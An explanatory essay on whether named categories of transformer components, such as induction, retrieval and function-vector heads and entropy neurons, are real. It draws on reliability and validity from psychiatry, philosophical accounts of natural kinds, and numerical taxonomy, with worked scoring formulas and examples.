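# Testing Whether Functional Categories of Neural Network Components Are Real When the Categories Overlap

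## Model components and how they get their names

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. Researchers name these parts for what they seem to do, such as the "induction heads", "retrieval heads" and "entropy neurons" in language models. Each name refers to a functional category, a class of parts that do the same job. One part often fits several categories, so it is unclear whether the categories reflect real divisions in the network or only the way people chose to measure and name things. Biologists who classify organisms and psychiatrists who classify disorders have argued over the same problem for decades, and some of their methods also apply to neural networks.

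### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It represents each token internally as a vector, a long list of numbers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use in many experiments, has 768 numbers per token and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

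The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from a vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, since later layers can use what earlier layers added. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the logits become probabilities.

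Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward network. An attention head moves information between token positions. At each position, it assigns weights that sum to one to that position and the earlier ones, takes the weighted average of their residual stream contents, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream at the current position. Separate matrices determine which positions the head attends to and what information it moves from them, so researchers can study the two separately. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B (2024) has 1,024.

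The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the stream. Each output of the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron.

Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers prefer to work with features. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses that word for the human-interpretable properties of the input that a model's activations encode. In practice, a feature is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers usually find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, with a penalty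 for using more than a few at a time. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a direction is most active and writes a description of that direction. Heads, neurons and features all count as components.

### From a pattern to a name: the induction head

Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained transformers with two layers and no feed-forward networks, and looked at where the heads attended in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Some second-layer heads kept attending to earlier copies of the token that was about to come next. For example, the name "Dursley" takes more than one token, so once it has appeared in full, its first token helps predict the rest. Elhage and colleagues remark that one well-known paragraph is weak evidence, so they also ran the model on random tokens, repeated three times. The heads behaved the same way, even though knowing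 which words usually follow which doesn't help with random tokens.

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, trace the induction mechanism on the sequence "a b c a b". A previous-token head in an early layer copies the identity of each token to the next position, so the position of c now contains the information that b came before it. At the second b, an induction head in a later layer matches the current token to that information, attends to c, and raises the logit of c, regardless of what the tokens mean.

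Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned the observation into a test that also works on large models, and to do so they defined the category by behaviour rather than by mechanism. On repeated random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Each property has a score. For prefix matching they generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times, and averaged the relevant attention weights over ten such examples. When a sequence of N tokens appears just twice, as in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), the score is a plain average over the second copy. With $k$ counting places within the sequence, it comes to

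$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \alpha(N+k \to k+1)$$

Here $\alpha(p \to q)$ is the attention weight from position $p$ to position $q$. The token at position $k$ repeats at position $N+k$, and the token that followed its first occurrence is at position $k+1$. The induction score is therefore the average fraction of a head's attention that goes to the position specified by the induction rule, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

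Labelling a head from its score requires a cut-off, and the definition that Olsson and colleagues gave doesn't include one. Fittschen and colleagues, who used sequences of 128 tokens, where chance is 1/128 or about 0.008, counted any head scoring above 0.3 as an induction head. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) requires a head to exceed the 95th percentile on both prefix matching and copying, which seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) takes the k heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. These rules are not interchangeable, because a top-k rule labels k heads as induction heads in any model, while a fixed cut-off can find none, as it did for a model that Fittschen and colleagues had trained only on a formal language of brackets.

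*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) also applies the name "induction head" to a model that mixes speech and text tokens, using the prefix-matching score as a proxy. Researchers have often dropped the copying half of the test. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) justifies this by arguing that nearly all heads have some copying ability, so the copying score separates induction heads from the rest less cleanly. That may well be right, but omitting the copying score means that two papers can use the same name for heads that passed different tests.

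### Other named components

Some names for attention heads are older than "induction head". In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues found heads in translation models that attended to neighbouring words, to grammatically related words, or to the rarest word in the sentence.

Other names came from studies of a single task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) explains how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and sorts the 26 heads involved into seven classes. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li et al., 2023) examines how a model picks up a task, such as giving antonyms, from a few examples in its prompt. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang et al., 2024) tests a model with questions about a sentence planted in a long,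 irrelevant text. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies the entropy neuron, a type named by Gurnee and colleagues, and introduces another type of neuron.

| Component | Job that its name refers to | Evidence that first supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Positional head | Attends to a neighbouring token | At least 90% of the time, the head's largest attention weight fell on one fixed relative position, in practice one token back or one ahead (Voita and colleagues) |
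| Previous-token head | Attends to the token just before | A first-layer head attended mainly one token back, and the weights of the induction heads drew on its output (Elhage and colleagues) |
| Duplicate-token head | Attends to an earlier copy of the current token | Two heads attended from the second mention of a name to the first, and did the same with random tokens (Wang and colleagues) |
| Name mover head | Copies a name to the output | Replacing the head's output with one from a prompt about other people cut the model's preference for the right name; the heads passed a copying test on over 95% of names, against under 20% for an average head (Wang and colleagues) |
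| Function vector (FV) head | Carries a compact encoding of the task that the examples show | Inserting the head's average output restored correct answers on prompts with scrambled examples (Todd and colleagues) |
| Retrieval head | Copies requested information out of a long text | In at least 10% of cases the head attended most to the very token that the model was producing; masking the top-scoring heads ruined retrieval, and masking random ones did far less harm (Wu and colleagues) |
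| Entropy neuron | Changes the model's confidence and mostly leaves its top prediction alone | Raising the neuron's activation changed the spread of the output probabilities more than it did for other neurons (Gurnee and colleagues) |
| Token frequency neuron | Shifts predictions towards or away from plain token frequencies | Ablation changed the distance between the model's output and the frequency distribution (Stolfo and colleagues) |

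The evidence in the last column varies in strength. The 90% rule for positional heads describes only where attention goes, whereas the evidence for FV heads comes from changing the model and observing the result. Attention patterns can be misleading evidence. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review experiments in which researchers drastically altered attention patterns and the predictions stayed the same.

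### Ablation, patching and probes

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what changes. The crude version sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the component's average output as a kind of constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of comparison prompts and so removes only the information that varies between prompts. A small effect does not prove that a component does nothing, since other components may do the same work. Voita and colleagues pruned 38 of 48 encoder heads from a translation model, with further training of the encoder, and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

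Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with one from another run. Todd and colleagues recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples of a task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer showed any task, and inserted the recorded average for one head at a time. The heads that most raised the probability of the right answer became the FV heads, ten of them in GPT-J. On questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, adding the sum of these heads' outputs to prompts with no examples raised accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%.

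A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property, such as whether the current word is a noun, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but this does not show whether the model uses it.

### Reliability, validity and reification

Star signs can illustrate reliability, validity and reification. Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent labelling gives the same result. Star signs are almost perfectly reliable, because anyone with a calendar can work out that a person born on 1 May is a Taurus. Validity is how well a category matches what its users claim for it. Astrologers claim that Taureans are stubborn, but birth dates do not sort people by temperament, so the category has no validity for that purpose. Reification is treating a label that somebody made for convenience as if it were a thing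 already shown to exist. Someone who says "He won't budge because he's a Taurus" reifies the star sign by treating it as the cause of his behaviour.

Two laboratories that compute the induction score with the same code on the same model will get nearly the same list of heads. Their agreement is not evidence that those heads perform the same function in ordinary text. It also cannot support a causal claim such as "the model repeated the phrase because of its induction heads."

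### Three meanings of "overlap"

Researchers use "overlap" to mean three different things, so a statement such as "retrieval heads overlap with induction heads" could mean any of them.

One kind of overlap is shared membership, where a single component belongs to two categories. Voita and colleagues found heads with several functions, such as linking both subjects to verbs and verbs to objects. Two studies classify head 1 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small differently. Wang and colleagues identified it as a duplicate-token head in the circuit they described, while Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, puts it in a new class of heads that test whether a token has appeared before. Shared membership can also depend on the cut-off. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that name mover heads and their backups score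 between 0.15 and 0.45 on the induction test. A threshold of 0.5 would exclude all of them from the induction category, one of 0.1 would include them all, and one of 0.3 would fall in the middle of their range.

A correlation between two scores describes all the components, including the many that fall into no category. Olsson and colleagues found that heads with positive prefix-matching scores were more likely to have positive copying scores. *HeadMem* (2026) reports a correlation, far beyond chance, between the induction score and the score it uses to detect retrieval heads. The seven heads that passed both 95th-percentile tests in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are weak evidence of the same relationship, since one would expect two or three out of 1,024 if the scores were unrelated. Two scores can be correlated across a thousand heads without any head passing both cut-offs, and a single head can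 pass both even if the scores are unrelated across all the others.

Nesting means that one category lies inside another. Some nesting follows from a definition. For example, a head that attends mostly to the previous token at least 90% of the time is a positional head under Voita and colleagues' rule. Other nesting has to be found by experiment. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) divides induction heads into token induction heads, which matter for verbatim copying, and concept induction heads, which carry over the meaning of a whole word or phrase at once. The paper supports this division by ablating each group and comparing the effects on different copying tasks.

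### Why a wrong label matters

Engineers already act on these names. To save memory on long texts, some systems compress what a model stores for each attention head, and *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists this kind of compression among the applications of retrieval heads. Wu and colleagues argue that certain earlier compression methods made models less factual because they discarded those heads. The damage is easy to miss because the model still writes fluently. In their test, a sentence planted in the text recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, but with the retrieval heads masked, the model advised going to the beach.

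Model editing, which changes particular parts of a network to alter its behavior, faces a different problem. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced, the induction heads signal where a name occurred earlier instead of predicting the next token, and other heads use this signal to suppress the name. Disabling the induction heads to stop a model from repeating text verbatim might also damage its ability to track who gave the drink to whom.

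Safety claims are even easier to get wrong. Kadem and Zheng describe work that suppresses toxic output by intervening on selected heads, but suppressing a behaviour doesn't show that the part responsible for it is gone. When Wang and colleagues removed every name mover head they had found in GPT-2 small, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads that had not looked important before began to perform the same function.

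## Stating what a category claims before testing it

Someone who calls an attention head an induction head may be making any of four claims. The first is that the head behaves a certain way on a test, such as a sequence of repeated random tokens. The second is that the head produces this behaviour by a particular mechanism, comparing the current token with information that a previous-token head has copied forward. The third is that the head plays a causal role in some task, such as learning from the examples in a prompt. The fourth is that induction heads form a kind, which recurs in other models and supports general conclusions.

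A head can satisfy the claim about behaviour without satisfying the one about mechanism. Suppose a researcher repeats a sequence of $N$ tokens once and computes the induction score. Throughout the second copy, the token specified by the induction rule lies exactly $N-1$ places back. A head that always attended $N-1$ places back, without comparing any tokens, would therefore get a perfect score. Such a head is unlikely, and a researcher could detect it by varying $N$.

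Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a similar distinction for explanations of whole models. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps also match the model's. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies, and removing or manipulating the part must remove or change the concept's effect on the model's predictions. For example, a part that represents addition should be active during addition, and the network should get sums wrong without it. Freiesleben complains that researchers are often too vague about representation to offer testable hypotheses,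 and so produce anecdotes.

### A narrow definition and a wide claim

The 2021 paper that introduced induction heads used the name for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Olsson and colleagues, many of whom had worked on that paper, admit that its definition was vague. Their own definition covers only prefix matching and copying, so any further claim about induction heads needed its own evidence.

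"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" sets out to show that the heads meeting this definition work by the known mechanism in small models, and that they might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. The paper defines in-context learning as later tokens in a text being easier to predict than earlier ones, and measures it as the model's loss (its prediction error) on the 500th token minus its loss on the 50th.

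"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports evidence from 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Induction heads formed early in training, at the same point that in-context learning improved sharply. Changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when in-context learning improved. Ablating the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

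Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence separately for each claim and model size. In small models without feed-forward layers, they rated the evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning as strong and causal. In large models they rated it as medium and correlational, so something else that develops at the same time could explain the result.

According to *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) dispute the wide claim, arguing that FV heads, rather than induction heads, are mainly responsible for learning a task from a few examples. Both sides could be right, since improving at a task after a few examples is different from predicting later tokens better. The dispute doesn't affect the narrow definition, under which a head that matches prefixes and copies is an induction head even if it contributes nothing to in-context learning.

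### Reification and wishful mnemonics

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made reification a main criticism in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), a history of attempts to measure intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman applied factor analysis, which summarises many correlated scores with a few numbers, and extracted a single factor, g, that he took to be general intelligence. L. L. Thurstone placed the axes of the analysis differently and got several separate abilities instead of a dominant g.

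Gould thought that both men had reified their results. *The Real Error of Cyril Burt*, a summary of his chapter on the subject, explains that Thurstone based his correction on no new test data, only on a prior belief that the tests measure something real in the mind. The same correlations fit either description, so they can't show which one is true. Defenders of factor analysis reply that it is still a sound way to study how people differ. Gould's argument also leaves open that other evidence could support g. A factor extracted from the scores of a thousand attention heads would also need evidence from outside those scores.

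*The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (Hyman, 2010) describes how reification has harmed psychiatry. Hyman directed the US National Institute of Mental Health from 1996 to 2001, when grant reviewers almost always required studies to use the categories of the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders. Researchers mostly knew that these categories were provisional, but still had to limit their questions to ones that fit them.

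Hyman gives schizophrenia as an example. Drugs reduced hallucinations and delusions, yet patients remained disabled, largely because of problems with working memory and control of thought. The DSM criteria did not mention these problems, so the US Food and Drug Administration held that it could not, by itself, accept them as a target for new drugs. Getting around this took a series of special meetings. A standard list of attention head types could narrow research in a similar way if researchers score every head for induction and retrieval and never look for anything else.

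In computer science, Drew McDermott made a related complaint in 1976 about programmers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his suggestion to rename the main loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it implements part of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, an online essay on Read the Sequences, repeats another of McDermott's examples. A program that stores the statement "happiness is a state of mind" seems to contain some psychology, but "happiness is a G1073" looks much more dubious. Mitchell adds that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test. The scores that define head types are named the same way.

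If retrieval heads were called "G0034 heads", for example, the main result of Wu and colleagues would still hold, because masking the top G0034 heads would still ruin performance on the planted-sentence test.

The claim "The model looks up facts with its G0034 heads" is less convincing. The score that defines these heads counts only verbatim copying, and a model could also find a fact and paraphrase it. The new name also makes it easier to ask whether these heads differ from induction heads. Once a model has copied the first few words of the planted sentence, an induction head will attend to the next word and promote it, so it could score well as a G0034 head without helping to find the sentence.

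### What "real" could mean

*On reification and natural kinds in psychiatry* (Nieweg, 2005) defines reification as mistaking an artificial kind for a natural one. Accusing someone of reification therefore requires an account of what makes a kind natural, and philosophers have offered several.

The strictest account requires a category to have an essence, which is a property that all its members and nothing else have and that explains their other properties. Gold is the standard example, because every gold atom has 79 protons and that number explains its chemistry. The objection is that few categories outside physics and chemistry qualify. Hyman reports, for example, that no single genetic variant is likely to prove necessary or sufficient for autism, schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

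Trained heads tend to implement algorithms only approximately, so an exact algorithm is probably a poor candidate for the essence of a head type. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found heads whose outputs mostly represented abstract variables but still carried some information about the particular tokens in the prompt.

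Richard Boyd proposed that a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some causal process keeps them together. Members of a species resemble one another because they share ancestors and interbreed, but a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. For induction heads, the cluster might include prefix matching, copying and reliance on a previous-token head. Training could keep these properties together, since attending to the right token does little to improve predictions unless the model also uses the information at that token.

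The philosopher Carl Craver has argued against Boyd that people partly decide where one causal mechanism ends and the next begins. For example, an induction circuit could include just two heads, or also every earlier component that affects them. Networks raise a further difficulty because no process maintains the cluster after training stops, so Boyd's account has to rely on the model's history.

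Peter Zachar, who writes on the philosophy of psychiatry, prefers the term "practical kinds". The world contains real patterns, but which ones belong in a classification depends on its purpose. An engineer compressing a model's memory might group all the heads that the model needs for long texts, while someone studying mechanisms would split that group. But almost any category is useful to somebody, and a category can be useful without being valid.

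Laura Franklin-Hall also ties kinds to purposes but sets a stricter standard. On this account, natural kinds are categories that would serve many agents with different aims and abilities, not only the people doing the research. A head type that helped with compression, model editing and predicting behaviour on new prompts would be a better candidate than one that helped with compression alone. It is hard to say which possible agents should count, and interpretability researchers are a poor sample of them because so many use the same models and tests.

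Boyd's account seems the most helpful for planning experiments because it makes predictions. Heads that have some of the properties in the cluster should tend to have the others, including properties not used to label them. Disrupting the process that binds the properties should also break up the cluster. Franklin-Hall's account is useful for checking whether a category is merely convenient.

Boyd's clusters are a kind of polythetic class, whose members each have most of the traits on a list, although no single trait is essential. A polythetic class need not have a cause that holds its traits together. The DSM uses polythetic criteria for many disorders. As Hyman explains, a diagnosis of major depression requires five of nine criteria, so two patients with the diagnosis may have only one criterion in common. If membership requires $k$ traits out of $n$, two members are certain to share only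 $2k-n$ of them, or none if that number is negative. With a rule of two out of four, two heads could belong to the same category and share none of the listed traits.

Polythetic categories cause trouble for research because an average over the members may describe none of them, and a finding about one member may not apply to the next. Olsson and colleagues required an induction head to do both prefix matching and copying, so their definition is not polythetic. But some later papers test only one of the two, and others look for a looser kind of matching. Across the literature, "induction head" has become something like a polythetic class, though nobody decided that it should.

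### The Robins and Guze validators

In 1970 the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed five sources of evidence for the validity of a diagnosis, using schizophrenia as their example. They expected the five sources to converge on valid definitions as knowledge grew. Hyman traces the third edition of the DSM (1980) to their ideas. Each source has a rough counterpart for model components.

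| Evidence about a disorder | Test on a component | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical description | Record what the component does on ordinary text, as well as on the test that defines the category | Patients arrive with their symptoms, whereas researchers choose the inputs and so limit which behaviours can appear |
| Laboratory studies | Look for evidence that did not enter the score, such as the structure of the weights or the effect of ablation | Researchers can remove a head and rerun the same input, which gives them stronger causal evidence than psychiatrists can get |
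| Delineation from other disorders | Score the component for neighbouring categories and look for a gap between members and non-members | One head may do several jobs, so membership of two categories need not mean that either is badly drawn |
| Follow-up over time | Score the component again on new prompts, at other points in training and after fine-tuning | A finished model does not change, so repeating the same measurement shows nothing about stability |
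| Family studies | Look for similar components in models trained from different random starting weights | Relatives share genes, but separately trained models share at most their design and data; a fine-tuned copy inherits nearly everything, so finding the same head there is weak evidence |

Robins and Guze treated a stable diagnosis as a sign of a valid one, because stability made an accidental combination of symptoms less likely. In a model that is still training, however, a head may really change its function, so a change over time doesn't necessarily count against the category. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* reports that in OLMo-2-7b, some of the heads that ended up copying whole words had earlier been good at copying single tokens. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

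In psychiatry, the five sources have not converged as Robins and Guze hoped. Tsou (2016), in *Natural kinds, psychiatric classification and the history of the DSM*, writes that DSM-III won wide praise for its reliable categories, but that the manual has persistently failed to provide valid ones. Robins and Guze also assumed that disorders are separate categories, but for many disorders Hyman finds no evidence of gaps between them or between illness and health.

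The brother or sister of someone with schizophrenia has about a 9% risk of developing it, compared with 1% in the general population. Hyman argues that such figures would be hard to explain if the major diagnoses were arbitrary inventions. But there is also strong evidence that schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and autism share genetic risk factors, so the boundaries between them may be in the wrong places. Similarly, finding induction heads in every large model would be good evidence that the label refers to something real, but it would not justify setting the cut-off at 0.3.

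### The many kinds of "induction" head

Several papers have extended the word "induction" to heads that copy something more abstract than a token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* introduced concept induction heads, and Yang and colleagues introduced symbolic induction heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) added function induction heads.

| Name | Where the head attends | What it passes on |
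|---|---|---|
| Induction head, or token induction head | The token after an earlier copy of the current one | That token |
| Concept induction head | The last token of a multi-token word | The meaning of the whole word |
| Symbolic induction head | The last item of each earlier example in the prompt | The place of the next token in a pattern, such as "same as the first" |
| Function induction head | The answers to earlier examples in the prompt | A change to make to the next answer, such as adding one |

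All of these heads attend to an earlier point in the text and carry information forward from it. This similarity doesn't mean they are the same heads, or even that they tend to occur together.

There is good evidence for separating token heads from concept heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* gives each head two scores. The token score measures how much the head raises the probability of the next token in a random sequence, and the concept score measures how much it raises the probability of the second token of a word that the model has not yet begun to write. The two scores were uncorrelated, and few heads ranked near the top on both. After the researchers ablated the top 32 token heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it had been told to copy.

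To test for symbolic induction heads, Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-70B patterns made of random tokens. In some prompts the third token of each example repeated the first (ABA), and in others it repeated the second (ABB). They then swapped activations between prompts in which the same token had different roles. A head's effect in this experiment correlated only 0.13 with its prefix-matching score, but 0.82 with its FV score. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads do not overlap with standard induction heads and are essentially the same set as FV heads.

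Neither conclusion quite follows. A few heads can score high on both measures even if the correlation across all heads is low. Yang and colleagues also computed the FV score on the same ABA and ABB tasks that they had used to find the symbolic heads, whereas the prefix-matching score came from repeated random tokens. Some of the difference between the correlations of 0.82 and 0.13 may therefore reflect the choice of task. Still, "symbolic induction head" and "FV head" are probably largely two names for the same group of heads, at least on these patterns.

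Function induction heads raise the opposite problem. Ye and colleagues gave models false sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", from which a model can infer that it should add one to each answer. In Gemma-2 (9B), they replaced the outputs of six heads with outputs from a run on ordinary sums. Accuracy on the false sums fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the correct sum every time. They named the heads "function induction" heads because the circuit resembles the one behind ordinary induction, with one group of heads attending to the preceding token and a later group attending to the earlier answers.

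These heads resemble FV heads in function, though. When Ye and colleagues added the outputs of the six heads and three weaker ones to an unrelated prompt, the model's predictions shifted towards the next number up. But the two groups had no heads in common in Llama-2 (7B). The function induction heads were in layers 29 to 31, and the FV heads that Todd and colleagues reported were all before layer 20. Ye and colleagues suggest that function induction heads may be a special case of the FV mechanism that operates in late layers when a task has a second step. Whether they count as FV heads depends on whether the category is a list of heads found on certain tasks or a causal role that other heads could also fill.

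*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* reports another kind of overlap, between concept induction heads and FV heads. In both Llama models it examines, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest FV score, although the two scores were only weakly correlated across all heads. In translation prompts, patching in the outputs of the top concept heads from another prompt changed which word the model translated but not the output language, while patching in the outputs of the top FV heads changed the language but not the word. The two labels therefore describe different roles, even if one head may take part in both.

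The term "retrieval head" has also changed meaning. Yang and colleagues use it for heads that turn an abstract variable back into a token, which doesn't involve long text. We shouldn't expect these to be the same heads that Wu and colleagues found just because they share a name.

### A template for category claims

"Induction heads are important for in-context learning" is hard to refute, because it doesn't specify which heads, which models or how important. A claim that can fail has roughly this form:

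> In [models], the components that [rule for admitting them] also [prediction about behaviour, mechanism, causal role or recurrence], at least [amount] more than [comparison components] do. [Result] would count against the claim.

The prediction should concern something that the admission rule does not already guarantee, and the researcher should fill in the amounts before running the experiment. Here is an example about causal role, with illustrative figures:

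> In Llama-2-7b, the 32 heads with the highest token-copying scores are needed for verbatim copying but not for translation. Mean-ablating these heads lowers accuracy at copying nonsense tokens by at least 30 percentage points more than mean-ablating 32 random heads from the same layers does. It lowers word-translation accuracy by less than 10 points. A smaller difference in copying or a larger loss in translation would count against the claim.

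A claim about a category should name the models it covers, because results vary between models. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, ablating token induction heads in Llama-2-7b damaged the copying of nonsense tokens but left translation intact. Results were similar in Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b but less clear in Pythia-6.9b, so the same claim about language models in general would be in doubt.

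## Choosing the units and the measurements

The induction score exists because Elhage and colleagues had already noticed induction. A researcher could instead measure many properties of every head, with no category in mind, and see which heads are similar. Biologists tried this with organisms in the late 1950s and called it numerical taxonomy. It is part of phenetics, which classifies organisms by overall similarity across many traits, without a theory of their ancestry. Pheneticists hoped that measuring enough traits would reveal the right groups regardless of what researchers already believed. It didn't, mostly for reasons that also apply to attention heads.

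### How numerical taxonomy works

Three groups came up with the idea independently and published it within thirteen months of one another, in 1957 and 1958. Sterner (2014), in *Well-Structured Biology*, describes them as mostly outsiders frustrated with expert taxonomy. Peter Sneath, who had trained in medicine, wondered whether his 38 strains of a bacterium made up two species. Robert Sokal, at the University of Kansas, bet over lunch that he could classify organisms better with mathematics than his colleagues did by eye. Charles Michener, the department's authority on bees, gave him data on 122 characters (traits) of 98 species, and accepted that the result slightly improved on his own classification.

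Sokal and Sneath set out the method in *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963). The taxonomist first chooses the units to classify, which can be specimens, species or larger groups. The taxonomist then makes a table with one row per unit and one column per character, using as many characters as possible and giving each the same weight. A formula calculates the similarity between each pair of rows, and a clustering algorithm builds a tree from the similarities. Each step uses only the output of the step before, so a taxonomist who dislikes the tree can't give one character more weight halfway through, and has to start again with different units, characters or algorithms.

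Gower (1971), in *A General Coefficient of Similarity and Some of Its Properties*, gave a formula that works for many kinds of character at once. The similarity of units $i$ and $j$ is an average over the characters $k$:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k \delta_{ijk}\, s_{ijk}}{\sum_k \delta_{ijk}}$$

Here $s_{ijk}$ is the agreement between the two units on character $k$, and $\delta_{ijk}$ is 1 if the comparison is possible and 0 if it isn't, for example because a measurement is missing. For a character with unordered values, such as colour, $s_{ijk}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a numerical character it is $1-|x_{ik}-x_{jk}|/R_k$, where $R_k$ is the character's range in the whole population or the sample. One minus $S_{ij}$ can serve as the distance between the units.

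Average linkage, a common clustering algorithm, starts with every unit on its own and joins the two closest. It then repeatedly joins the two closest groups, measuring the distance between groups as the average distance between their members, until one group remains. In the resulting tree, each pair of units has a height at which they first join the same group.

The cophenetic correlation checks how well the tree preserves the original distances. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two units and $t_{ij}$ is the height at which the tree joins them, it is the ordinary correlation between the two over all pairs:

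$$c = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)(t_{ij}-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)^2\,\sum_{i<j}(t_{ij}-\bar t)^2}}$$

A value near 1 means that the tree summarizes the data well, while a low value means that the algorithm has imposed a tree structure that fits the data poorly.

### Why more characters were supposed to help

In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a short retrospective, Sneath describes the goal as "objective groupings". He and Sokal argued that different taxonomists should arrive at the same ones. They assumed that most genes affect several characters and that most characters depend on several genes (the nexus hypothesis). They also assumed that no large class of genes affects only one kind of character, such as the skeleton (the nonspecificity hypothesis). If both are true, almost any large set of characters is a fair sample of the genome. The proportion of characters on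 which two organisms match should then become steadier as more characters are added, just as a poll's result does as more people are asked. The sample needn't cover much of the genome, and they estimated that even a hundred characters were unlikely to represent more than 15% of it.

But a pollster draws people at random from a known population, whereas taxonomists record the characters they can see and have thought to measure. Sterner concludes that the argument was insufficient and that nothing has clearly replaced it.

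A similar argument applies to attention heads, although they don't have genomes. Suppose a researcher compares two heads by ablating each of them on random documents from a fixed corpus. The result will stabilize as the number of documents grows, but it will only describe how the heads compare under ablation on that corpus. Comparing their attention patterns may give a quite different result. Nobody knows what a fair sample of all possible measurements of a head would look like.

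### Counting one trait twice

Here are three imaginary heads, with scores that can range from 0 to 1:

| Head | Induction score | FV score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Head A looks like an induction head, C looks like a function vector head, and B looks like both. By Gower's formula, the distance from B to A is the average of 0.1 and 0.6, and the distance from B to C is the average of 0.6 and 0.1. Both distances are 0.35, so there is no reason to group B with one rather than the other.

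Now suppose the researcher adds a second induction measure, perhaps the same test with different random tokens, and every head gets the same score as before. The distance from B to A becomes (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.6)/3 = 0.27, and the distance from B to C becomes (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1)/3 = 0.43. The algorithm will now group B with A because the researcher counted one trait twice, even though the second measure added no new information about the heads.

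The cophenetic correlation does not detect this problem, because it only compares the tree with the distances, and here the distances are at fault. With the original two measures, average linkage has to break a tie, and the correlation is 0.50 either way. Adding the duplicate measure raises it to 0.79, which makes the tree look more trustworthy.

Numerical taxonomists excluded characters that were logically redundant. That rule would exclude an exact copy, but probably not an induction score on sequences of 50 tokens alongside one on sequences of 128, since neither strictly implies the other. Gower encountered a version of this problem with characters that have subsidiary characters. One proposal gave a main character more weight the more subsidiary ones it had. Gower objected that anyone who searched hard enough could find as many subsidiary characters as they wanted, and suggested counting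 the main character once and letting the subsidiary ones adjust its score. A researcher can do much the same with heads by averaging all the induction measures into one, which returns B to a distance of 0.35 from both A and C.

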